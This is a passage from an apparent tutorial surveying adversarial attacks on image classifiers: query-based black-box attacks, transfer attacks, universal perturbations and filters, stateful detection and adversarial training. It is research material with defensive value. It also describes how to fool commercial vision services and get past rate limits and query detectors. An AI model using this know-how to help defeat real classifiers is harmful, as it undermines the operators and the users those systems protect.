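The published settings use 50 noisy copies per estimate, in 25 pairs, which is too few to determine 150,528 slopes. For the goldfish photograph, an estimate from 25 directions would typically be about 89 degrees away from the true gradient. But if the score is roughly linear, a step along this estimate still changes the score about five times as much as a random step of the same length, and nearly always in the right direction. Taking many steps based on rough estimates uses queries better than taking a few based on accurate ones.

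Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with random target labels and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attacks in the last two rows start differently because the target label doesn't appear in the answer for the original photograph. The attacker begins with a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original, adjusting the mixture so that the target label stays in the answer. When the system gives no score, the attacker creates a substitute by submitting 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture and counting how often the target label comes back. Each probability in the formula then takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for much of the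 increase to 2.7 million queries.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the second method on Google Cloud Vision, whose full list of labels was unknown and whose scores didn't add up to one. They started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like a group of skiers but had "dog" as its top label, at 91%. Its colour values differed from those of the original skiing photograph by at most about 25 grey levels, which is a generous limit. The service still listed "snow", "winter" and "ice". They gave no query count for this picture, but *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts it at roughly 20,000.

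### Random search

An attacker who can see the system's scores can also try changes without estimating the gradient and keep any that bring the image closer to being misclassified. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) adds or subtracts one random direction at a time, in fewer than 20 lines of code. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) chooses the changes more cleverly.

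Their L∞ attack first covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering the red, green and blue values by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, randomly chooses whether to move all the values in the square to the top or the bottom of their permitted ranges. If the lead of "goldfish" over the next-best class shrinks, the attacker keeps the square, and otherwise discards it. The first squares would be 50 pixels wide for the goldfish photograph, and later ones get smaller on a fixed schedule.

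The squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters also cover small squares. Among shapes with the same number of pixels, a square contains the most complete filter positions, so altering it can disturb the first layer most. On ResNet-50, changing square blocks with one direction per colour took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for changing the same number of scattered pixels in random directions.

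That test is close to the running case. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted only those that ResNet-50 labelled correctly before the attack. With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on all of them and took a median of 11 queries. On Inception v3 it failed on 0.3%, with a median of 24. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the photographs. These attacks accepted any wrong label, which accounts for much of the difference from the 11,550 queries in the table above. The budget is also larger than the usual 8/255, and a smaller one would presumably require more queries.

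Random search can beat methods that use the true gradient. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network against L∞ perturbations. With an L2 budget of 2, projected gradient descent left the network's accuracy at 59.8% after 100 restarts, while Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 16.7%. This network's gradients are a poor guide for L2 attacks, but Square Attack doesn't use them.

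### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for attackers who see only the label. Unlike most attacks, it starts with a perturbation that is far too large and then shrinks it.

For an untargeted attack on the goldfish photograph, the attacker starts from random static that the model doesn't label "goldfish". For a targeted attack, the starting picture can be any that the model gives the target label. At each step the attacker tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the new picture if its label is still wrong and returns to the previous one if the label is "goldfish" again. When the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. The attacker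 therefore shortens these moves if far fewer do and lengthens them if more do.

On ResNet-50, the median perturbation was only about 15% longer in L2 than DeepFool's, even though the method uses only labels. But it needed an average of 1.2 million queries, whereas DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. The final perturbation typically changed a colour value by only about 0.08 grey levels, so rounding would remove much of this precision on a service that accepts only image files.

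An attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture looked to a person like a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, with no trace of the Dalmatian it started from, but the network still labelled it "Dalmatian".

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noticed that the Boundary Attack wastes its failures. A probe that brings back the label "goldfish" also shows which side of the boundary it landed on. Their attack repeats three steps:

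1. It moves the misclassified picture towards the original by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary, and stops just on the wrong-label side.
2. It submits $B$ copies with tiny random changes $\delta u_b$ and averages the directions:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is "goldfish".

3. It moves along $g$, away from the "goldfish" region, halving the step until the label is wrong, and then starts again.

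The second step works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every probe would return the same answer. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows as the search continues.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The table gives the median of the largest change to any colour value, in grey levels.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
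|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 15 | 157 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 4 | 152 | 56 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2 | 83 | 23 |

With a budget of 8 grey levels, HopSkipJump would thus need between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to fool this network on half of the photographs. Making the network give a chosen label is far harder, and 20,000 queries were not enough to do so for half of the photographs at that budget. This is partly because the search can get stuck when it starts from a randomly chosen photograph of the target class.

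Recent work has concentrated on that start. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) move every colour value up or down by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find a pattern of pluses and minuses. On an ImageNet network, a pattern pointing towards a photograph of the target class reached the target label at some size of change in 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for one pointing towards a photograph of another class. GuidedRay tests each of many varied patterns with one query, then refines one that works. It had a higher success rate than five other label-only attacks at every query limit tested, from 500 to 5,000.

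For untargeted attacks, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the first pattern from the coarse and fine detail in the photograph itself, which requires no queries (*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). On ResNet-50, this pattern reached the boundary at an average of 20 grey levels, while ordinary random noise needed 93. Their full attack beat the previous best by 32.5% in success rate when both had only 50 queries. Other attacks save queries by using directions from a surrogate model, as in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025).

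### Searching a smaller space

Random probes are inefficient because nearly all directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions are useless. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that the useful directions lie in a much smaller space. The loss depends on the pixels only through the class scores, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those scores. With 1,000 classes, the loss gradient must lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions.

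The argument is correct for any one picture, but the space differs between pictures and can change during an attack, so experiments are needed to show whether a single small space works for all of them. Liu, Shi and colleagues calculated gradients for 9,000 other images on a public network, DenseNet-121, and emphasised the parts that mattered most to the network's decisions. They then trained an autoencoder on the results. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. The attacker draws short random lists, and the rebuilding half turns them into full-size patterns that resemble real gradients. These patterns replace the random noise in an existing attack such as HopSkipJump.

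Searching fewer dimensions saves queries because each query improves the gradient estimate more. For a fixed number of queries, the estimate's alignment with the true gradient improves by roughly the square root of the reduction in dimensions. If the space were a hundred times smaller and still contained the useful directions, the same number of queries would give an estimate about ten times better aligned.

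The table shows the median L2 size of the perturbations that HopSkipJump found for 100 images per network, and the share of images still labelled correctly at an L2 budget of 2. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attack.

| Network and dataset | Median L2, ordinary search | Median L2, restricted search | Still correct, ordinary search | Still correct, restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
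| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 | 39% | 20% |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 51% | 31% |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200 (birds) | 2.64 | 0.82 | 66% | 20% |
| ResNet-34, Stanford Cars | 2.94 | 2.51 | 73% | 59% |

The restricted search shortened the perturbation by about a third on both ImageNet networks, 69% on the bird network and 15% on the car network. On the bird network, it reduced accuracy to 66% with fewer than 1,000 queries, while the ordinary search needed about 10,000.

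Liu, Shi and colleagues attribute the bird result to the narrowness of the dataset, since a network that sees only birds may rely on fewer features. That explanation predicts a large gain on cars too, but there was none with HopSkipJump. The network changes along with the dataset in every row except the first two, so the table can't separate their effects.

The choice of images for learning the space also matters. The ImageNet results above used a space learned from other ImageNet photographs. When the researchers switched to Caltech-101, a smaller collection of everyday objects, the median for the vision transformer rose from 1.07 to 1.35, while EfficientNet's hardly changed. Against a network trained from scratch to recognize birds, even a space learned from photographs of faces cut the median from 1.81 to about 0.76.

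### Cost, speed limits and detection

The price of queries was once a serious obstacle. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500 in 2018. At that rate, their median label-only attack would have cost about $6,500, and a single finite-difference gradient for the goldfish photograph about $717. An attack with 5,000 queries would have cost $6, and Square Attack, which needed 73 queries on average, would have been free.

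Rate limits are a weak barrier for the same reason. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported that Google allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, a full Boundary Attack of 1.2 million queries would have taken about 11 hours, and an attack of 5,000 queries less than three minutes. Both limits are a greater obstacle to someone altering thousands of photographs than to someone altering one.

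Rounding the scores interferes more directly with gradient estimation. If a service reports whole percentages, a probe that changes the probability by a hundredth of a point returns the same number, and the estimated slope is zero. Square Attack would also stall more often, because it keeps a square only if the score improves. The attacker can make larger changes or switch to the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump, which ignore the scores and so aren't affected by rounding. Rounding can therefore raise the number of queries, but it can't prevent the attack.

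A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. Hundreds of nearly identical goldfish pictures from one account are unusual, even if each looks harmless. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences in which the queries are too similar to each other. They also introduced query blinding, a class of attacks designed to get past such a defence.

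The system compares each new picture with its nearest neighbours in the history, using a trained network to judge similarity. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises this as needing too much computation for large datasets. The system also clears its history after each detection, so it catches only a small share of an attack's queries, and an attacker with several accounts can carry on. *Blacklight*'s own detector is faster and is meant to remove these weaknesses, but it had a detection rate of 0% against the 2026 attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues.

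The operator could respond by flagging pictures even when they are less alike, but this might also flag someone who uploads twenty shots of the same fish in the same tank. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries such a detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

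## Will a perturbation made on one model, or for one photograph, work on another?

An attacker who can't query a private classifier can calculate a perturbation on a downloaded ResNet-50 instead, but it often won't work on the private classifier. Wang and colleagues measured how well perturbations transfer between models, using 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs and a budget of 16/255. Ten plain sign steps on ResNet-50 made that network misclassify 99.6% of the photographs. VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassified 36.5% of the same altered photographs, and a vision transformer (ViT) misclassified 7.5%.

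These rates include photographs that the attacked model would get wrong anyway, so the real effect on the transformer may be even smaller. The problem is clearest for an adversarially trained network in the same benchmark, which got 39.7% of the photographs wrong after a ten-step attack, 40.0% after a single-step attack and 40.6% after a stronger attack. It probably gets nearly 40% wrong with no attack.

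### Why a perturbation can overfit its surrogate

A single large step computed on ResNet-50 fools that network 49.2% of the time, VGG-16 54.6% of the time and the transformer 11.9% of the time. The nine extra gradients therefore make the attack much better on the surrogate and worse on the other models. This resembles overfitting in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, where calculating the perturbation corresponds to training and trying it on an unknown victim model corresponds to testing.

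The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how this can happen. Its weights were 2, −3, 1.5 and −1, and a sign step of size ε lowered its score by 7.5ε. Suppose it is the surrogate, and the victim is a second made-up classifier with weights of 1, −2, −1.5 and 1. The victim's weights have the same signs as the surrogate's for the first two pixels but opposite signs for the last two, so the same step lowers the victim's score by only 0.5ε. If the attacker changed only the first two pixels, the victim's score would fall by 3ε, though the surrogate's would fall by 5ε instead of 7.5ε. To improve transfer, an attacker has to find changes that work on both models without being able to inspect the victim.

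The gradients of real networks may differ even more. In slides on a 2016 study of transfer, Gao (2017) lists the finding that the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost at right angles to each other, although their decision boundaries align well. Perturbations can still transfer, because a small overlap can be enough, as with the rough gradient estimates in the last section. A perturbation 87 degrees away from the victim model's gradient would raise a roughly linear loss about 20 times as much as typical random noise of the same length.

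Crawford and colleagues found that nearly all successful perturbations at 8/255 also affected other copies of the same network. A pattern that five ResNet-50s have learned may have much less effect on a transformer, which has a different design.

### Four ways to improve transfer

**Momentum.** The attacker keeps a running total of the gradients and steps in the direction of its signs:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

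Attackers usually set μ to 1, so that old gradients count as much as new ones. A gradient that keeps changing sign then largely cancels out, while one that keeps the same sign builds up. In the benchmark, this raised success from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on the transformer. These rates are only slightly better than those of a single step, but the success rate on ResNet-50 stays at 99.9%.

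**Transformed copies.** A perturbation that works only at one exact size and position probably depends on details of the surrogate. The attacker can therefore apply random transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$ to the picture and average the gradients:

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(T_i(x),\, y\big).$$

One of the simplest versions, Diverse Inputs, randomly resizes the picture and pads it back to a fixed size. Combined with momentum, it reached 71.0% on VGG-16 and 27.5% on the transformer. Another version cuts the picture into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, and it reached 96.8% and 54.3%. The strongest, OPS, combines transformations with random noise and reached 98.8% and 90.6%.

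**Flat regions of the loss.** Suppose the victim's loss has roughly the same shape as the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. A picture on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may then miss the victim's peak, while a picture on a broad plateau is more likely to stay on high ground. Reverse adversarial perturbation looks for such a plateau by making the worst nearby point as good as possible for the attacker:

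$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} L(x'+n,\, y).$$

The attacker first finds the small change that lowers the loss most, then takes a step that raises the loss at that point. This method reached 87.8% on VGG-16 but only 23.8% on the transformer. A later method called MEF, which samples the neighbourhood more thoroughly, reached 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on the transformer.

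Zhang and colleagues point out that the loss can look flat close to the picture and still drop sharply nearby. They measure flatness by combining the largest fall in the loss within a neighbourhood with the steepest gradient there. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack fooled a vision transformer 48.7% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best of six rivals. The lead was larger with Inception v3 as the surrogate, at 56.7% to 50.7%. Their settings require 800 gradients per photograph, whereas plain sign steps need ten. They also report a success rate at least 5% higher than the rivals' on Baidu's commercial image service, but they tested only 60 photographs, so the difference could be as few as three photographs.

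**Several surrogates.** A perturbation that fools several different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. The idea goes back to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, who wanted to make an unknown model give a chosen label. A survey of the field, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives their objective for a target label $t$ and $k$ surrogates as

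$$\text{minimise } -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x', t)\Big) + \lambda\,\|x'-x\|,$$

where $J_i(x', t)$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the target, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and λ controls how much the size of the perturbation counts. They tested it on five networks, using four as surrogates and the fifth as the victim, and rotating through all five.

Researchers also tested altered photographs on Clarifai.com, a commercial service, without knowing its model or training data. They had altered each photograph to make one or more other models, called surrogates, give it a chosen wrong label. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the photographs made using VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made using several surrogates. Clarifai used different labels from the surrogates, so it often could not return the exact target label, but it returned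 a label close to the target for 18% of the photographs made using several surrogates.

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together as surrogates. That left four of the benchmark's eight ordinary networks unseen, all of them transformers. On two of these, ViT and Swin, success rose from 14.5% to 32.2% and from 28.1% to 65.3%, compared with momentum on ResNet-50 alone.

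| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten sign steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation | 99.9% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23.8% | 53.7% |
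| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Four surrogates | 99.4% | surrogate | surrogate | 32.2% | 65.3% |

Every row used ResNet-50 as a surrogate. Any of the ordinary networks in the table would probably misclassify the goldfish photograph if it were altered with the best of these methods, at least when pixel values can change by up to 16 grey levels.

### Newer methods that lose to older ones

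The benchmark covers more than a hundred attacks, and Wang and colleagues found that several newer ones do worse than older baselines. VMI-FGSM, an older baseline that corrects each gradient using the gradients of nearby pictures, had an average success rate of 52.7% across eight ordinary networks and five defended systems. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Among methods that transform the picture, two that hide parts of it averaged about 40%, while plain resizing and padding averaged 49.6%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Some papers left out strong baselines, and some tested a transformation method only against attacks that don't transform the picture.

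Some of their conclusions are stronger than their figures support. They write that adjusting the weight of each surrogate works better than simple averaging, but averaging fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time on average, while the four adaptive methods they cite ranged from 39.7% to 55.3%. The most successful method, at 71.0%, instead samples many slightly different versions of the surrogates.

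Targeted attacks try to make a system give a particular wrong label, which is much harder on an unknown transformer than causing any mistake at all. Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere Attack, which was designed for this task, as the best of the targeted attacks that transform the picture. It made ViT, a transformer, give the chosen label 23.0% of the time. L2T, an untargeted method that they adapted for comparison, did so 41.5% of the time and also had a higher average across all 13 systems. Simple averaging over four surrogate models produced the chosen label for 99.7% of photographs on ResNet-50 but for none on ViT.

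### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can also use an adversarially trained network as the surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 networks and compared how well perturbations transferred from them and from ordinary versions. For the main test they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16 grey levels. Their attack uses momentum and averages the gradient over versions of the picture from near black to full brightness. The table shows the victims' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

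| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained models resisted perturbations made on ordinary surrogates fairly well, but not those made on adversarially trained surrogates. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. In a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Different networks are more likely to share features like the head, body and legs. The explanation fits the earlier distinction between robust and non-robust features, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it.

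Against ordinary victims, adversarially trained surrogates had an advantage of only about six percentage points on average, and it disappeared when surrogate and victim came from the same family. Perturbations made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of the larger DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while those made on the adversarially trained version reduced it to 12.0%. The advantage also disappeared within the EfficientNet and vision transformer families. Adversarial training could help much more across families. Perturbations from the ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to 53.1%, while those from the adversarially trained version reduced it to 34.6%.

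Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training may give attackers better surrogates. But they trained their networks to resist changes of only 2 grey levels, then attacked them with changes of up to 16. Networks trained to resist larger changes might withstand transferred perturbations better, and might also make better or worse surrogates, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Does a larger budget help?

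In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) found that raising the limit on perturbation size barely increased transfer between networks on medical images, even though a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and many more. They tested seven networks and seven attacks on chest X-rays and pictures of tissue, skin lesions and retinas. As the limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the transfer rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% from one convolutional network to another, and between 91.4% and 92.8% from one transformer to another. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size.

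A simpler explanation is that the networks may have misclassified most of the images before the attack. They had learned to recognise ImageNet categories, such as goldfish and school buses, and the researchers didn't train them further on medical images, so there is no reason to expect them to label a skin lesion correctly. The success rate counted every wrong answer after the attack, so if most answers were already wrong, the curve would start high and have little room to rise. Even a network that guessed at random among the five retina classes would be wrong 80% of the time. Accuracy on the unaltered images would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it.

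Other results support the same conclusion. Six of the seven attacks, from a single sign step to the most elaborate, had nearly identical transfer rates of 80.5% to 81.4%, whereas the choice of attack made a large difference in the ImageNet benchmark. The seventh attack, which combined several surrogates, reached 92.3%, but it used every network in the family the victims came from, so the surrogates seem to have included the victim itself. Attacks on transformers also had a "success rate" of 100% on the chest X-rays, both when the attacker knew the model and when the perturbation came from another one.

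An attack's success rate can also genuinely stay flat as the allowed pixel change grows. If an attacker knows an ordinary network's parameters, changing pixels by even 2 grey levels may fool it nearly every time, so allowing larger changes can't add much. This could explain some of the white-box results, but hardly a 75% transfer rate with such small changes.

An attack's success rises steeply with its budget when the network classifies most photographs correctly and has some resistance to attack. Awad and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained ResNet-50 directly, using projected gradient descent on 50,000 photographs. Its accuracy was 60.6% without an attack, 45.3% at a budget of 1 grey level, 20.6% at 3 and 8.2% at 5. Assuming the attack corrected no mistakes, its success on photographs first labelled correctly rose from 25% at 1 grey level to 87% at 5. This was a white-box test,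 so it doesn't show how quickly the success of transferred perturbations would rise.

### One perturbation for many photographs

So far, the attacker has calculated a new perturbation for each photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation $v$ that changes the label of most photographs:

$$P\big(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big) \ge r, \qquad \|v\|_p \le \xi,$$

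where $r$ is the share of photographs to be fooled and ξ is the budget. The method goes through a set of training photographs one at a time, starting with $v = 0$:

1. If $v$ already changes the photograph's label, move on to the next one.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the photograph across a decision boundary, and add it to $v$.
3. If $v$ now exceeds the budget, shrink or clip it to fit.

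The attacker repeats this until $v$ fools a large enough share of the set. With 10,000 training photographs and a maximum change of 10 grey levels, $v$ changed the label of 84.0% of 50,000 new photographs on ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. The rates on five other networks ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. With only 500 training photographs, one for every two ImageNet classes, $v$ still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs.

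Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the perturbations "quasi-imperceptible", based on example pictures rather than a test with viewers. One perturbation fooled CaffeNet 85% of the time, while random noise of the same L2 length fooled it 10% of the time. That length was 2,000 grey levels, or about 5 per colour value in an image the size of the goldfish photograph.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" suggests that one perturbation can work on many photographs because the decision boundaries near them have similar orientations. The researchers collected the shortest directions to the boundary from many photographs and found that a small number of patterns accounted for most of them. A random mixture of the 100 most important patterns, with a length of 2,000, fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of other photographs. The altered photographs also tended to receive one of a few labels, which may cover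 unusually large regions of the image space.

Universal perturbations also transfer between models. The one calculated on ResNet-152 changed VGG-16's label on 47.0% of photographs and GoogLeNet's on 50.5%. One calculated on VGG-19 changed the label on at least 53% for every network tested. These rates are higher than the 36.5% that ten plain steps on ResNet-50 achieved against VGG-16, even though the universal perturbations had a smaller budget. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the test of universal perturbations counts any change of label and uses different surrogates. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of photographs, so it can't depend on the details of one, and this may also make it depend less on the details of one network. Someone with no software for calculating gradients could add a ready-made pattern to the goldfish photograph and have a fair chance of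 changing its label.

### An image filter as an attack

A universal perturbation for a 224 by 224 photograph still has 150,528 values. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, reduced the attack to a 3 by 3 image filter for each colour, or 27 numbers. The change to each colour value is a weighted sum of that value and its eight neighbours, so the perturbation depends on the photograph even though the filter $k$ does not:

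$$x' = x + k * x.$$

The filter was trained on up to 3,000 photographs to raise the network's loss on its original labels, with a penalty on large weights to limit the visible change. Once the filter is trained, the attacker can use it to alter a new photograph without gradients or queries. In one filter for ResNet-50, the nine weights add up to nearly zero, so areas of even colour barely change and most of the perturbation falls on edges and texture. A standard edge-detecting filter, without this training, worked no better than noise on VGG-13 and ResNet-50.

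The paper's abstract gives success rates of 30% to 80% for 3 by 3 filters, while its introduction gives 45% to 94%. Both need to be read alongside the visibility. Warnecke and Rieck measure it by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the perturbation grows:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{d},$$

where $d$ is the root-mean-square change in grey levels. Their main tests use a PSNR of 20, which corresponds to a typical change of 25.5 grey levels. A universal perturbation limited to 10 grey levels can't have a PSNR below 28. They describe the changes at 20 as "hardly noticeable" in the introduction, but later say that viewers can spot blurring in places. At a PSNR of 30, or about 8 grey levels, they consider the changes imperceptible.

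The filters transferred well at the more visible setting. The filter learned on ResNet-50 was 93% as successful on VGG-13 as VGG-13's own filter, and 82% as successful on Inception v3 as Inception v3's own. At a PSNR of 30, both figures fell to about half. The filter learned on VGG-13 was 98% as successful on ResNet-50 as ResNet-50's own filter, and slightly more successful on Inception v3 than Inception v3's own.

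## Which models are harder to fool, and at what cost?

In the transfer benchmark, perturbations calculated on ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer much less often than they fooled VGG-16. Transformers may be harder to fool, or the perturbations may work better on networks that resemble ResNet-50. To find out, researchers have to calculate a separate perturbation for each model they test. They also need models that differ only in architecture, because the transformers in such comparisons are often larger than the convolutional networks and trained differently.

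### Ordinary models all fail

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The two models are similar in size (about 25 and 22 million parameters) and in accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs (76.9% and 76.8%). The researchers tested them with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, and counted a photograph as safe only if all four failed. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.001 of its full range, about a quarter of a grey level, the transformer still labelled 22.1% of the photographs correctly and ResNet-50 17.8%. When the limit was four grey levels (4/255), both scored 0%. The transformer did better only at the smaller limit, where the changes are too small for an ordinary image file to store.

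Earlier studies had reported a bigger advantage, but Bai and colleagues point out that these studies compared ResNet-50 with the larger ViT-B, which has about 86 million parameters. One of these studies, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), found that when all models were trained on the same mid-sized dataset, enlarging transformers helped no more than enlarging ResNets on most tests.

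Large-scale pretraining doesn't protect a model either. LLaVA-v1.5, which answers questions about pictures, uses a CLIP image encoder, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) rates its robustness as low because its developers used no adversarial training. Larger models and more training data do help against cruder alterations. Across the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested with masks and image distortions, a tenfold increase in model size cut attack success by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data cut it by 3.2%. More data didn't always help. Distortions fooled a CLIP-style model trained on 2 billion image–text pairs 37.5% of the time, and a similar model trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs 35.6% of the time. None of these attacks used the model's gradient, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models resist perturbations calculated from it.

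### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the network on perturbed pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and the average runs over the training pictures and their labels. The maximisation is an attack on the current network. The minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the attacked pictures.

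Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent, each moving the colour values by 2 grey levels, to raise the loss.
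3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and adjust the parameters to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The attack has to start afresh each time, because the parameters have changed.

Adversarial training pushes a linear classifier to ignore patterns fainter than the attacker's budget. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε (an L∞ budget) can lower the correct class's lead by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight on pixel value $i$. Suppose pixel value $i$ is typically $m_i$ above the midpoint between the two classes in goldfish photographs and $m_i$ below it in tench photographs. A positive weight then adds $w_i m_i$ to the correct class's average lead, but the attacker can take away $\varepsilon w_i$, so the weight helps only if $m_i$ is larger than ε.

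Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for training a robust network. They reduced the computation by training first on pictures of 112 by 112 pixels with a single attack step, then briefly on full-size pictures with three steps. Starting with the smaller pictures cut computation by about three quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and robust accuracy by 2.0.

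Many researchers now use a variant called TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network responds differently to a picture and its altered version. A setting called β controls the penalty's strength. Raising β should trade clean accuracy for robustness, but the gain in robustness can be small relative to the accuracy lost. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% and then fell to 70.7%.

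### How researchers test a defence

A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. The documentation of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. Before any attack, the model labels 92% of them correctly. Plain projected gradient descent lowers its accuracy to 58%, while the first attack in AutoAttack lowers the same model's accuracy to 54%.

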